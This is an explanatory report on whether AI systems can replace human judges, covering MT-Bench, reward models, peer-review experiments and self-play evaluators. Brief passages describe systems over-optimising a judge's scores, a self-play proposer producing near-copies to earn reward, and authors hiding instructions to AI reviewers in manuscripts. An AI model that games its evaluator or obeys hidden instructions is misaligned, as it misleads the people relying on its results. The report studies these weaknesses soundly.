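# Whether AI systems can replace human judges as reliable evaluators

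## What an AI judge is and what makes a judge reliable

An AI judge is a learned system that gives a verdict on a piece of work. The verdict may be a score, a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a preference for one piece over another. AI judges now mark essays, review scientific papers, rank chatbot answers and supply the reward that trains other AI systems, all tasks that people used to do. Most are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and follow written instructions. Researchers disagree about whether these verdicts can replace human ones, partly because "reliable" can refer to two different properties.

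### One comparison from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks two chatbots a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds. The user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model without any training as an assistant, gives three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, writes a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

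The judge is GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It receives a single block of text containing the instructions, the conversation, and the two chatbots' answers, labeled A and B. The instructions tell it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. It is told to write a short explanation first and end with a code letter, which is A, B, or C for a tie. In its explanation, GPT-4 described LLaMA's answer as repetitive and Vicuna's as "relevant and accurate", and it chose Vicuna.

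Most people would probably agree with GPT-4's choice of Vicuna, but GPT-4's explanation is weaker because it missed an error in Vicuna's answer. According to that answer, rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, whereas bond purchases normally push those rates down. The verdict would still count as a success if we measured only how often GPT-4 and people pick the same answer.

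An AI judge can also grade a single answer, usually by rating it from 1 to 10. With many chatbots, this takes less work than comparing answers in pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots. The prompt may also include a rubric (a written list of criteria for scoring) or a model answer. Model answers help because a judge can accept a wrong answer to a maths question that it can solve correctly. In one of the team's cases, the correct total for a pile of books was $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295, and GPT-4 judged $295 correct, although it reached $280 when it solved the question alone. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. When the team had GPT-4 solve each question first and then put that solution into the prompt, the failures fell to 3.

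### Five kinds of evaluator

GPT-4 in these examples is a *prompted language model*. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents such a judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is its context (the question, the rubric, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge must fill in anything missing from x and C using what it learned in training, or do without it.

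The *value network* of a game program is older and simpler. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and outputs suggested moves and a number v, which estimates how the game will end. When the game ends, the rules determine the true result z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)². This requires no human labels, and z is never wrong. Outside games, it is much harder to get a correct result at the end of every attempt.

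A *reward model* is an AI judge whose scores train another system. In the standard recipe, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, people look at pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Engineers then take a language model, fit it with an output layer that produces a single score r in place of text, and adjust it until the scores predict the choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j is

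P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The model also learns any consistent mistakes in the choices it is trained on. A newer type, the generative reward model, writes a critique of the answer before scoring it, which makes it similar to a prompted judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human preferences, reports training both types. The generative type worked only when it started from a model that reasons before it answers.

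An *agent* judge gathers evidence before giving its verdict. It may run the code it is judging, open the files that the code produced, or look up a cited source. You et al. require at least one step that obtains evidence, tests a particular claim, or revises a judgement in the light of another check. Asking one model for the same overall score five times and taking a vote does not qualify. Gathering evidence can help a lot when the decisive facts lie outside the text. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) introduced the method on DevAI, a set of 55 software tasks in which AI agents build AI programs. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that in one comparison on DevAI, the agent judge departed from the majority of human judges 0.3% of the time and a prompted judge 31% of the time. There is less evidence to find when a judge compares fixed pairs of answers. You et al. compared small systems on JudgeBench,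 where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, and the best agent scored 66.7% against 67.7% for the best reward model without such checks. They add that tests of this sort only partly capture the value of seeking evidence.

A *formal checker* does not learn, so it is not an AI judge, but it is the standard people often have in mind when they ask for a trustworthy one. Lean, the best-known example in mathematics, has a small trusted core that checks proofs from untrusted sources, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes. An AI system can find a proof by any method, since the core accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. The core cannot check whether the formal statement matches the one in the accompanying paper, so someone still has to read and compare them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for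 mathematicians who use Lean, looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves an intermediate corollary.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers test an AI judge against reference labels, which are verdicts, usually human ones, that serve as the standard. In chess the rules provide the verdict, but in most other work people provide it, and their labels depend on exactly what they were asked. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) show this in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* with SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency on a scale from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries side by side. Later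 studies tested AI judges against those ratings but had the judges rate one summary or a pair at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one study did not define fluency. When a judge and the raters disagree under those conditions, it is hard to tell which is at fault.

*Reliability*, in the narrow sense, is how consistent a judge's verdicts are when it evaluates the same work repeatedly. *Validity* is how well those verdicts measure the quality people want to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. Averaging many verdicts from one judge reduces random error but not systematic error.

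A judge can be highly repeatable and still wrong, so repeatability alone proves very little. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from a very small chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100, then had two AI judges score the same answers three times each. One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average (1 would be perfect) and ran 23 points too high. The people agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two of them, so disagreement among them cannot explain the gap. Both AI judges were small models, far behind the strongest current ones, so these figures don't show how well a good judge would do.

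*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first. Its verdicts would be perfectly repeatable but would provide no information about the answers. Reliability is still necessary, because a verdict that changes from one run to the next cannot be tracking a quality that has stayed the same.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge's validity with two conditions. The verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the relevant quality, such as a change of format, and it should change after a small edit that does. Most earlier work had checked only the first condition, steadiness. When the team compared seven judges at a high level of steadiness, the judges scored 0.945 on the first condition and 0.319 on the second.

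In this report, "reliable" means both consistent and accurate. A school that uses AI to mark essays needs the same essay to get the same mark on any day, and it needs better essays to get higher marks.

### Why AI judges spread, and the 2023 study

Before language models could judge, developers who wanted quick scores relied on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. These metrics are cheap and give the same result every time, but they work badly on open questions because two good answers may share hardly any phrases. People can judge such answers but are slow and expensive. *Agent-as-a-Judge* reports that three human evaluators took 86.5 hours and cost about $1,300 on the DevAI tasks, while the agent judge took two hours and cost $31, and a prompted judge took 11 minutes and cost $30. Short comparisons cost far less. The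 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in spring 2026 cost between $0.15 and $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, so reading a 2,000-token comparison cost at most one cent.

Developers needed some evidence that these low-cost verdicts were usable, and many found it in the study by Zheng and colleagues. The team wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, maths and role-play. Six chatbots answered the questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students earning around $35 an hour, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a win counted only if the same answer won both times.

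The team defined agreement as the chance that two different judges, picked at random, vote the same way on a random question. On the opening questions, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%, where random voting would give 33%. On the follow-ups, again with ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 67% of the time. In a further 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them. The main finding was that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other.

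GPT-4's small lead over the humans comes partly from how agreement is calculated. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that usually sides with the majority will therefore have a higher agreement rate than the people in that majority. The average also mixes hard cases with easy ones. Agreement ranged from 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for those of very different quality.

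Newer models agree with MT-Bench's human votes about as often as earlier ones did. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including leading models of early 2026, and all of them matched the votes between 79% and 85% of the time, excluding ties and without correcting for chance agreement. On JudgeBench, where the reference is a correct answer and not a preference, the same judges ranged from 65% to 96%. The most likely explanation is that disagreement among the human voters limits scores on MT-Bench, since no judge can agree with people much more than they agree with one another. The votes also partly follow appearances, as Chen and colleagues reproduced 67.4% of them with a model that used only the surface form of the answers. High agreement on MT-Bench therefore shows that a judge shares many human preferences, but not how well those preferences track quality.

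There are four views on whether AI judges can replace people. Some researchers think AI judges can take over now, since they already agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Others expect self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, to train good evaluators outside games too. A more cautious group accepts an AI judge once people have labelled a sample of the same work and used those labels to estimate and correct the judge's errors. A fourth group thinks people should keep doing some of the judging, however well an AI's verdicts match theirs.

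## The view that AI judges can already replace human ones

People who hold this view start from the shortcomings of human judges. Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues that an AI reviewer is best compared with the median human one. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) describes that person as tired, overburdened and unpaid. For people who hold this view, an AI judge's mistakes don't rule it out, since human judges make mistakes too. They would choose between the two by comparing how many mistakes each makes and how much each costs. The argument applies to essay marking and many other tasks, but its best evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers.

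### An older result from psychology

Psychologists had a version of this debate decades before language models. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a parolee will reoffend or a student will get good grades. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts of the case in their head. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula or table combines the facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly all of them.

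Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison between formulas and experts with 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly beat experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Experience didn't help the experts much, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person they were assessing.

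Part of the explanation is that a formula gives the same weight to the same fact every time, while an expert's weights vary from case to case. Meehl did see one advantage for experts. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, an expert would take the leg into account, while the formula doesn't include it. A language model can read about the broken leg, so it may combine some of the strengths of formulas and experts.

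The analogy is imperfect because no comparable outcome shows whether a reviewer judged a paper correctly. Meehl's formulas were fitted to known outcomes, and researchers could later check whether a parolee had reoffended. Researchers who compare AI and human reviews must instead rely on someone's opinion of the reviews or on a partial substitute such as later citations.

### How far human reviewers disagree

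Human review uses a great deal of time. Times Higher Education's *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed* puts it at 12 million hours a year, assuming 30,000 journals that each publish 50 papers, with two reviewers per paper and four hours per review. That leaves out editors' time and the many papers that journals reject. Much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, almost always without pay, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

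Human verdicts also depend heavily on who gives them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreements over 203 of 882 papers in 2021, or 23%.

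These rates look low only because both committees rejected most papers. In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7%. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The actual rate, 23%, was only about a third lower. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if decisions that the committees had marked as borderline count as agreement.

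Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the scores. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

y = f + b + ε

where f is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances came out at 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. So after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no significant correlation with how often other researchers had cited them (0.05). The scores of rejected papers did correlate with citations, which suggests that the reviewers could recognise weak papers but could not rank good ones.

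More recent reviewing seems to be about as inconsistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) simulated second committees for 2017 to 2025 from the public scores of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The estimated disagreement rate was 20% to 25%, with no robust trend over time. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the method gave 21.9% where the 2021 NeurIPS experiment had found 26.6% among papers that reached a decision.

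AI reviewers disagree as well. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026) describes Agents for Science, a Stanford conference for AI-written papers where three AI systems reviewed every submission. *Research Analysis*, an AI-assisted study of the scores, reports an average disagreement of 2.4 points on a six-point scale. One system's scores averaged 2.3 and another's 4.2, so much of the disagreement came from a consistent difference in strictness, which a conference could correct. Without that correction, an author's score depends heavily on which system reviews the paper.

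### Paid experts against Claude

Bloom proposed a simple experiment in which researchers and editors compare human and AI reviews of the same papers. In October 2026, the Harvard researchers King and Worthington published a similar experiment, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They chose unusually good human reviews so that nobody could attribute the AI's better performance to tired volunteer reviewers.

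The reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are well paid, read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The study covered all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews, as ten papers had two reviews each.

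Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, then reviewed each paper once under each of two conditions. In the *matched* condition, it received the paper and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, with no tools. In the *tuned* condition, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. King and Worthington wrote the prompt before any judging began and did not adjust it to the results.

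In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), the main judge was GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. It compared two reviews of a paper overall, then in up to seven areas such as methods and sources, and also rated each review from 0 to 10. It made every comparison with the reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed, so the human review never won. (One of the paper's figures seems to show 134 wins, as EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out.) The average ratings were 8.7 for the AI reviews and 6.0 for the human ones.

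*人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, says the AI won every comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources, 99% of those on figures and tables, and 92% each on theory, framing and communication. The gap in ratings was widest for sources (9.55 for the AI against 4.73 for human reviewers) and for figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), which many human reviewers did not mention. Much of the lead on sources came from web search, without which Claude won only 62% of those comparisons.

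King and Worthington also checked whether the reviews were accurate, this time using the matched AI reviews. They split each review into separate claims about the paper and had a language model compare every claim with the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer said robustness checks were missing when they were in section 5. The model found an error in 15.9% of its checks on human claims (152 of 956) and 5.5% of its checks on Claude's (57 of 1,039). It found at least one error in 64% of the human reviews and 37% of Claude's.

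The checking model seems to have been accurate. People examined 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87, and in the other three it had wrongly marked Claude down. It also caught all 258 false statements the researchers had planted. The tuned reviews cited 651 works with a standard identifier, and a database search found that all of them existed.

Several further checks dealt with possible flaws in the comparison, and 新智元 lists the results:

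- **Length.** Among 44 pairs of similar length, the AI review won all 44.
- **Style.** AI judges may favour AI-written text, so Claude rewrote the human reviews in its own style while keeping their points. They still won nothing, and their average rating slipped from 5.93 to 5.87.
- **Weak human reviews.** Using only the top-rated 40% of human reviews, the researchers picked the 28 that came closest to the AI's. The human review lost every time.
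- **Memory.** Claude might have seen the published versions of older papers in training. Without web access, however, its reviews averaged 8.2 on papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026.
- **Choice of model.** Claude and GPT took turns as reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons, and AI reviews won more than 90% whichever model judged.

GPT-5.5 made its overall choices without seeing the papers. When King and Worthington later gave it the full papers, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

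### What rests on the human editors alone

The study uses Claude to review papers and GPT-5.5 to judge the reviews. Nearly all the figures above, including most of the robustness checks, depend on an AI's judgments, so someone who doubts AI judges will not accept them as evidence that Claude did well.

The human evidence on which review is better comes from three former editors of leading journals, who each compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87%. But these were not 30 independent comparisons, because 新智元 reports that the editors agreed with one another 80% of the time, which can only be calculated if they saw the same pairs. If all three saw the same ten, the figures imply that most of the editors preferred the AI review in nine pairs and the human review in one. Nine out of ten is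 compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The editors also had not read the papers. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that they could not judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its author or a reviewer would. They could see that a review was clear, specific and thorough, but not whether it had found the paper's real problem. The accuracy check fills only part of this gap. It covers statements about what the manuscript contains, so it would miss a serious mistake such as calling a good idea unimportant.

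The editors' choices are even weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.5 judges. It agreed with them 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another, a result similar to that of the 2023 study of GPT-4. But GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair where it had a consistent preference, so a rule that always chose the AI review, without reading either one, would also have matched the editors 87% of the time. A proper test would need pairs in which the human review was sometimes better, or in which both reviews came from the same kind of reviewer.

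*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several other objections, including that few of the papers were qualitative and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, a conflict of interest that his paper discloses. This conflict seems unlikely to have favoured the AI, since the results make rapidPeer's own reviewers look worse.

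A larger limitation is that rapidPeer's reviewers give advice but do not decide whether a journal should publish a paper. Turner accepts the study as evidence that AI can help authors improve papers, but wants an accountable person to decide which papers matter enough to publish. The study can't settle who should decide, because neither Claude nor the human reviewers had to give a verdict on the paper.

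### AI reviews at a real conference

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, at a cost of under $1 per paper. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, then criticised and revised its own draft. It could run code and search the literature. Each paper still had at least two human reviews, and the AI review was clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation.

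Authors, reviewers and organisers returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria. AI reviews led most in finding technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points nobody had considered (0.61). They were rated worse for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI could not tell how new or important a paper was.

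The survey is weaker evidence than a blind comparison because people chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from an AI. But its respondents, unlike the Harvard editors, knew the papers. Among reviewers and organisers, 47% said the AI had found problems that a person would have struggled to find, and 49% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

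The two studies seem to conflict on accuracy. The AAAI respondents thought the AI made more technical errors than people, while King and Worthington found that it made fewer. The main reason may be that the AAAI reviews date from autumn 2025 and came from an older model. The measures also differ. The AAAI figure is based on what readers noticed, and readers may look harder for mistakes in a review labelled as AI-written.

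Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single prompt. It found 76% of the errors of correctness but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance, which fits the complaint in the survey. The test included only AI systems, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

King and Worthington note that two smaller comparisons from 2026 reached opposite results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors scored reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were written by AI, and they rated Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. Both results may be right, because the *BMJ Open* study compared the content of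 the reviews while the cardiology study used editors' ratings, and the AI systems also differed. The results may also depend on who rates the reviews. Li cites another 2026 study in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

Purely human review is becoming harder to find. Scalene, a newsletter on peer review, reports that a detector now finds some AI-generated text in nearly 40% of reviews at the journal *Organization Science*. At ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers whom the organisers had assigned to work without AI admitted using it anyway, 新智元 reports. This strengthens the case for replacement in one respect, because a journal that refuses to use AI may still get AI reviews, from systems and prompts it did not choose and cannot check.

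### What happens when the reviews count

None of these studies measured whether papers got better. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not follow the authors' revisions. A review that impresses an editor can still lead an author to do two months of pointless work. Most journals also require authors to answer every comment, but neither rapidPeer nor AAAI-26 required this for AI reviews. Li, who has seen an AI produce more than 30 points on one paper, found no study of how AI reviews would work under that rule.

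Authors would also change how they write if an AI's verdict decided publication. Some AAAI-26 respondents feared that people would tailor papers to the AI's preferences at the expense of the science. The evidence so far comes from papers whose authors mostly had no reason to do this. The rapidPeer authors wrote for human readers, and the AAAI-26 system was new and gave no scores. If the verdict did decide publication, authors could run the same model themselves and revise until the verdict was favorable, whether or not the paper had improved. Some might also hide instructions to the AI in the manuscript. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that current tools are vulnerable to deception.

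King and Worthington propose making such tailoring part of the process. Journals would publish an official review prompt, and authors would submit the resulting AI review with their paper and a letter explaining any disagreements. In Turner's account, the editor would also see a second AI review from a secret prompt, call in people for hard cases and make the final decision. The secret prompt offers some protection, because a paper that satisfies only the public one would stand out. This protection is weaker if both prompts run on the same model, since whatever fools the model under one prompt may well fool it under the other.

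Replacing many reviewers with one model would also change the pattern of mistakes. Inconsistent human review is unfair to individual authors, but it gives a good paper rejected by one committee a reasonable chance with the next. Cortes and Lawrence make this point about their own results, arguing that if some errors are unavoidable, variation can keep a particular type of paper from being rejected every time. A single AI reviewer that undervalued some kind of unusual work would reject it at every journal that used the system.

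## The view that self-play can train evaluators outside games

An AI judge that learns from human verdicts may pick up human mistakes, and it needs new verdicts whenever the work changes. Self-play, in which a system learns from contests or tasks that it or its copies generate, could avoid both problems. The method has produced programs that evaluate board-game positions better than any person. Supporters expect it to produce good evaluators of essays, research plans and other open-ended work too. But self-play in games relies on rules that determine who won, and an essay has no such rules.

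### How AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It had learned partly from 30 million positions in games between human experts, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules of Go alone. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well.

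For each position, AlphaZero's network gives the predicted result v and a list p of probabilities for the possible moves. It starts with random settings, so both outputs are useless at first. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a search, which simulates many ways the game could continue. The search favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much, and it uses v to evaluate the positions they lead to. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. The result is π, a list of how often the simulations chose each move, and the program picks its move from that list.
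2. When the game ends, the program stores each position with its π and z, the true result under the rules.
3. The network trains on a random sample of positions from recent games, and the updated network plays the next ones.

In the third step, training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. If v was 0.6, the term is 0.16 if the player went on to win (z = 1) and 2.56 if the player lost (z = −1). The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search, by multiplying each move's π by the logarithm of its p and adding up the results. If the search spent 80% of its simulations on a move that the network had given a probability of 10%, that move adds 1.84 to the loss. It would add only 0.18 if the network had given it 80%. The third term, where θ stands for the network's parameters and c is a small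 constant, penalises large parameters. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a guard against overfitting, where the network fits the stored games too closely and does worse on new ones.

The loop improves because looking ahead usually finds better moves than a first guess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that search makes each new game slightly better than the games already in the training data. The network learns to immediately predict moves that the search took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from those better predictions. But π depends on the network's own estimates, so if training used π alone, a mistake in v could mislead the search and the network would then learn from the misleading result. The game's result, z, prevents this because the rules determine it.

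Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength came largely from judging which positions were worth examining. But the team used 5,000 specialised chips during those four hours just to generate games.

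### Why an equilibrium strategy is safe

Chess, shogi and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such games, sound self-play methods move towards an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's equilibrium strategy is to pick one of the three options at random. Against this strategy, an opponent who always plays rock wins, loses and draws equally often, as does an opponent who uses any other strategy.

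The same reasoning applies to every two-player zero-sum game. At equilibrium, your opponent is already doing as well as possible against your strategy, so any change they make leaves their result the same or worse. Since their loss is your gain, your result stays the same or improves. If the game favours neither side, you will not lose on average, whoever you play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, mostly from Meta, 2022) adds that self-play could solve any finite game of this kind, given enough memory and computing power. This is why AlphaZero did not need to study human games to beat people or programs it had never played.

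Real programs only approximate an equilibrium. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), describes DORA, a program trained by self-play on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. DORA scored 78% against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. The researchers then trained a second program purely to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of the time. A program can therefore be much better than people and still lose to an opponent that has practised against it. An AI judge is in a similar position whenever its scores are used to train another system, because that system can learn to push up its score without improving its work (over-optimisation).

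### Seven-player Diplomacy

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at the same time and need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so allies have to coordinate through their moves. If one player attacks and another supports the attack, the two orders must match exactly. Several plans may be equally good if both allies choose the same one.

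The game can therefore have many equilibria, and a strategy that works well in one may fail against players who follow another. The safety argument also fails, because when one of seven players changes strategy, the change can hurt you without helping that player. The benefit may go to someone else, or the two of you may fail to coordinate.

DORA showed this pattern when it learned the seven-player game from scratch. Equal players would each score 14.3% on average. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. The team also trained a second DORA by the same method with a different random start. One copy of either DORA playing six copies of the other scored 7.5% in one matchup and 3.2% in the reverse. This suggests that each DORA played well by its own conventions, which the other did not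 share.

The 2022 paper found a remedy, which was to keep self-play close to human play. Its program, Diplodocus, assumes that each player maximises

u − λ · D(π, τ)

where u is the expected score, π is the player's strategy, τ is a model that imitates human players, and D measures how far π departs from τ. A larger λ keeps play closer to human habits. The team ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game pitting one program against six humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among all participants who played more than two games.

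Most judging outside games resembles Diplomacy in that it depends partly on what people expect. Readers' expectations help determine whether a summary is useful or an explanation is clear. An evaluator that learned only from copies of itself could settle on consistent standards that no reader shared. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of an agent that learned to communicate purely through self-play, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Language models start from human text, which reduces this risk, but further training can still move them away from it.

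### Tasks that a computer can check

The argument for taking self-play beyond games starts with tasks whose answers can be checked, such as many programming tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model both sets and solves puzzles about short Python programs. To set a puzzle, it typically writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. When solving, it must work out one of the three from the others: the output, an input that would produce that output, or a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether it succeeded.

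A correct answer earns the solver 1 point. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r̄, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

A puzzle that the solver gets right one time in four earns the proposer 0.75, while an impossible one earns nothing. This rule encourages the proposer to write puzzles that are hard but solvable, much as AlphaZero always plays an opponent of its own strength.

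Zhao et al. trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way, without any maths problems, and their average maths scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on human-selected coding tasks gained only 0.65 points in maths on average. Larger models gained more overall than smaller ones.

A later experiment suggests that learning to set better puzzles contributed little to the gain in maths. *CompassPlay* (2026) reran the method on a similar model, whose maths score rose from 40.5 to 47.7. In a single run that rewarded only the solver, the score reached 48.0. Rewarding the proposer helped somewhat with coding (56.9 against 55.0), but most of the benefit seems to have come from practice on puzzles with correct answers.

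A checker can confirm that an answer is right without showing that the task was worth setting. *CompassPlay* also tried self-play on theorems in Lean, the formal proof checker. Its proposer was shown a theorem that the solver had already proved, and received a higher reward for new theorems whose proofs would train the solver in a similar direction. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies of the one it had been shown. The proofs were valid, but the solver had little to learn from them. The problem eased once the reward also depended on how different the new theorem was from the original.

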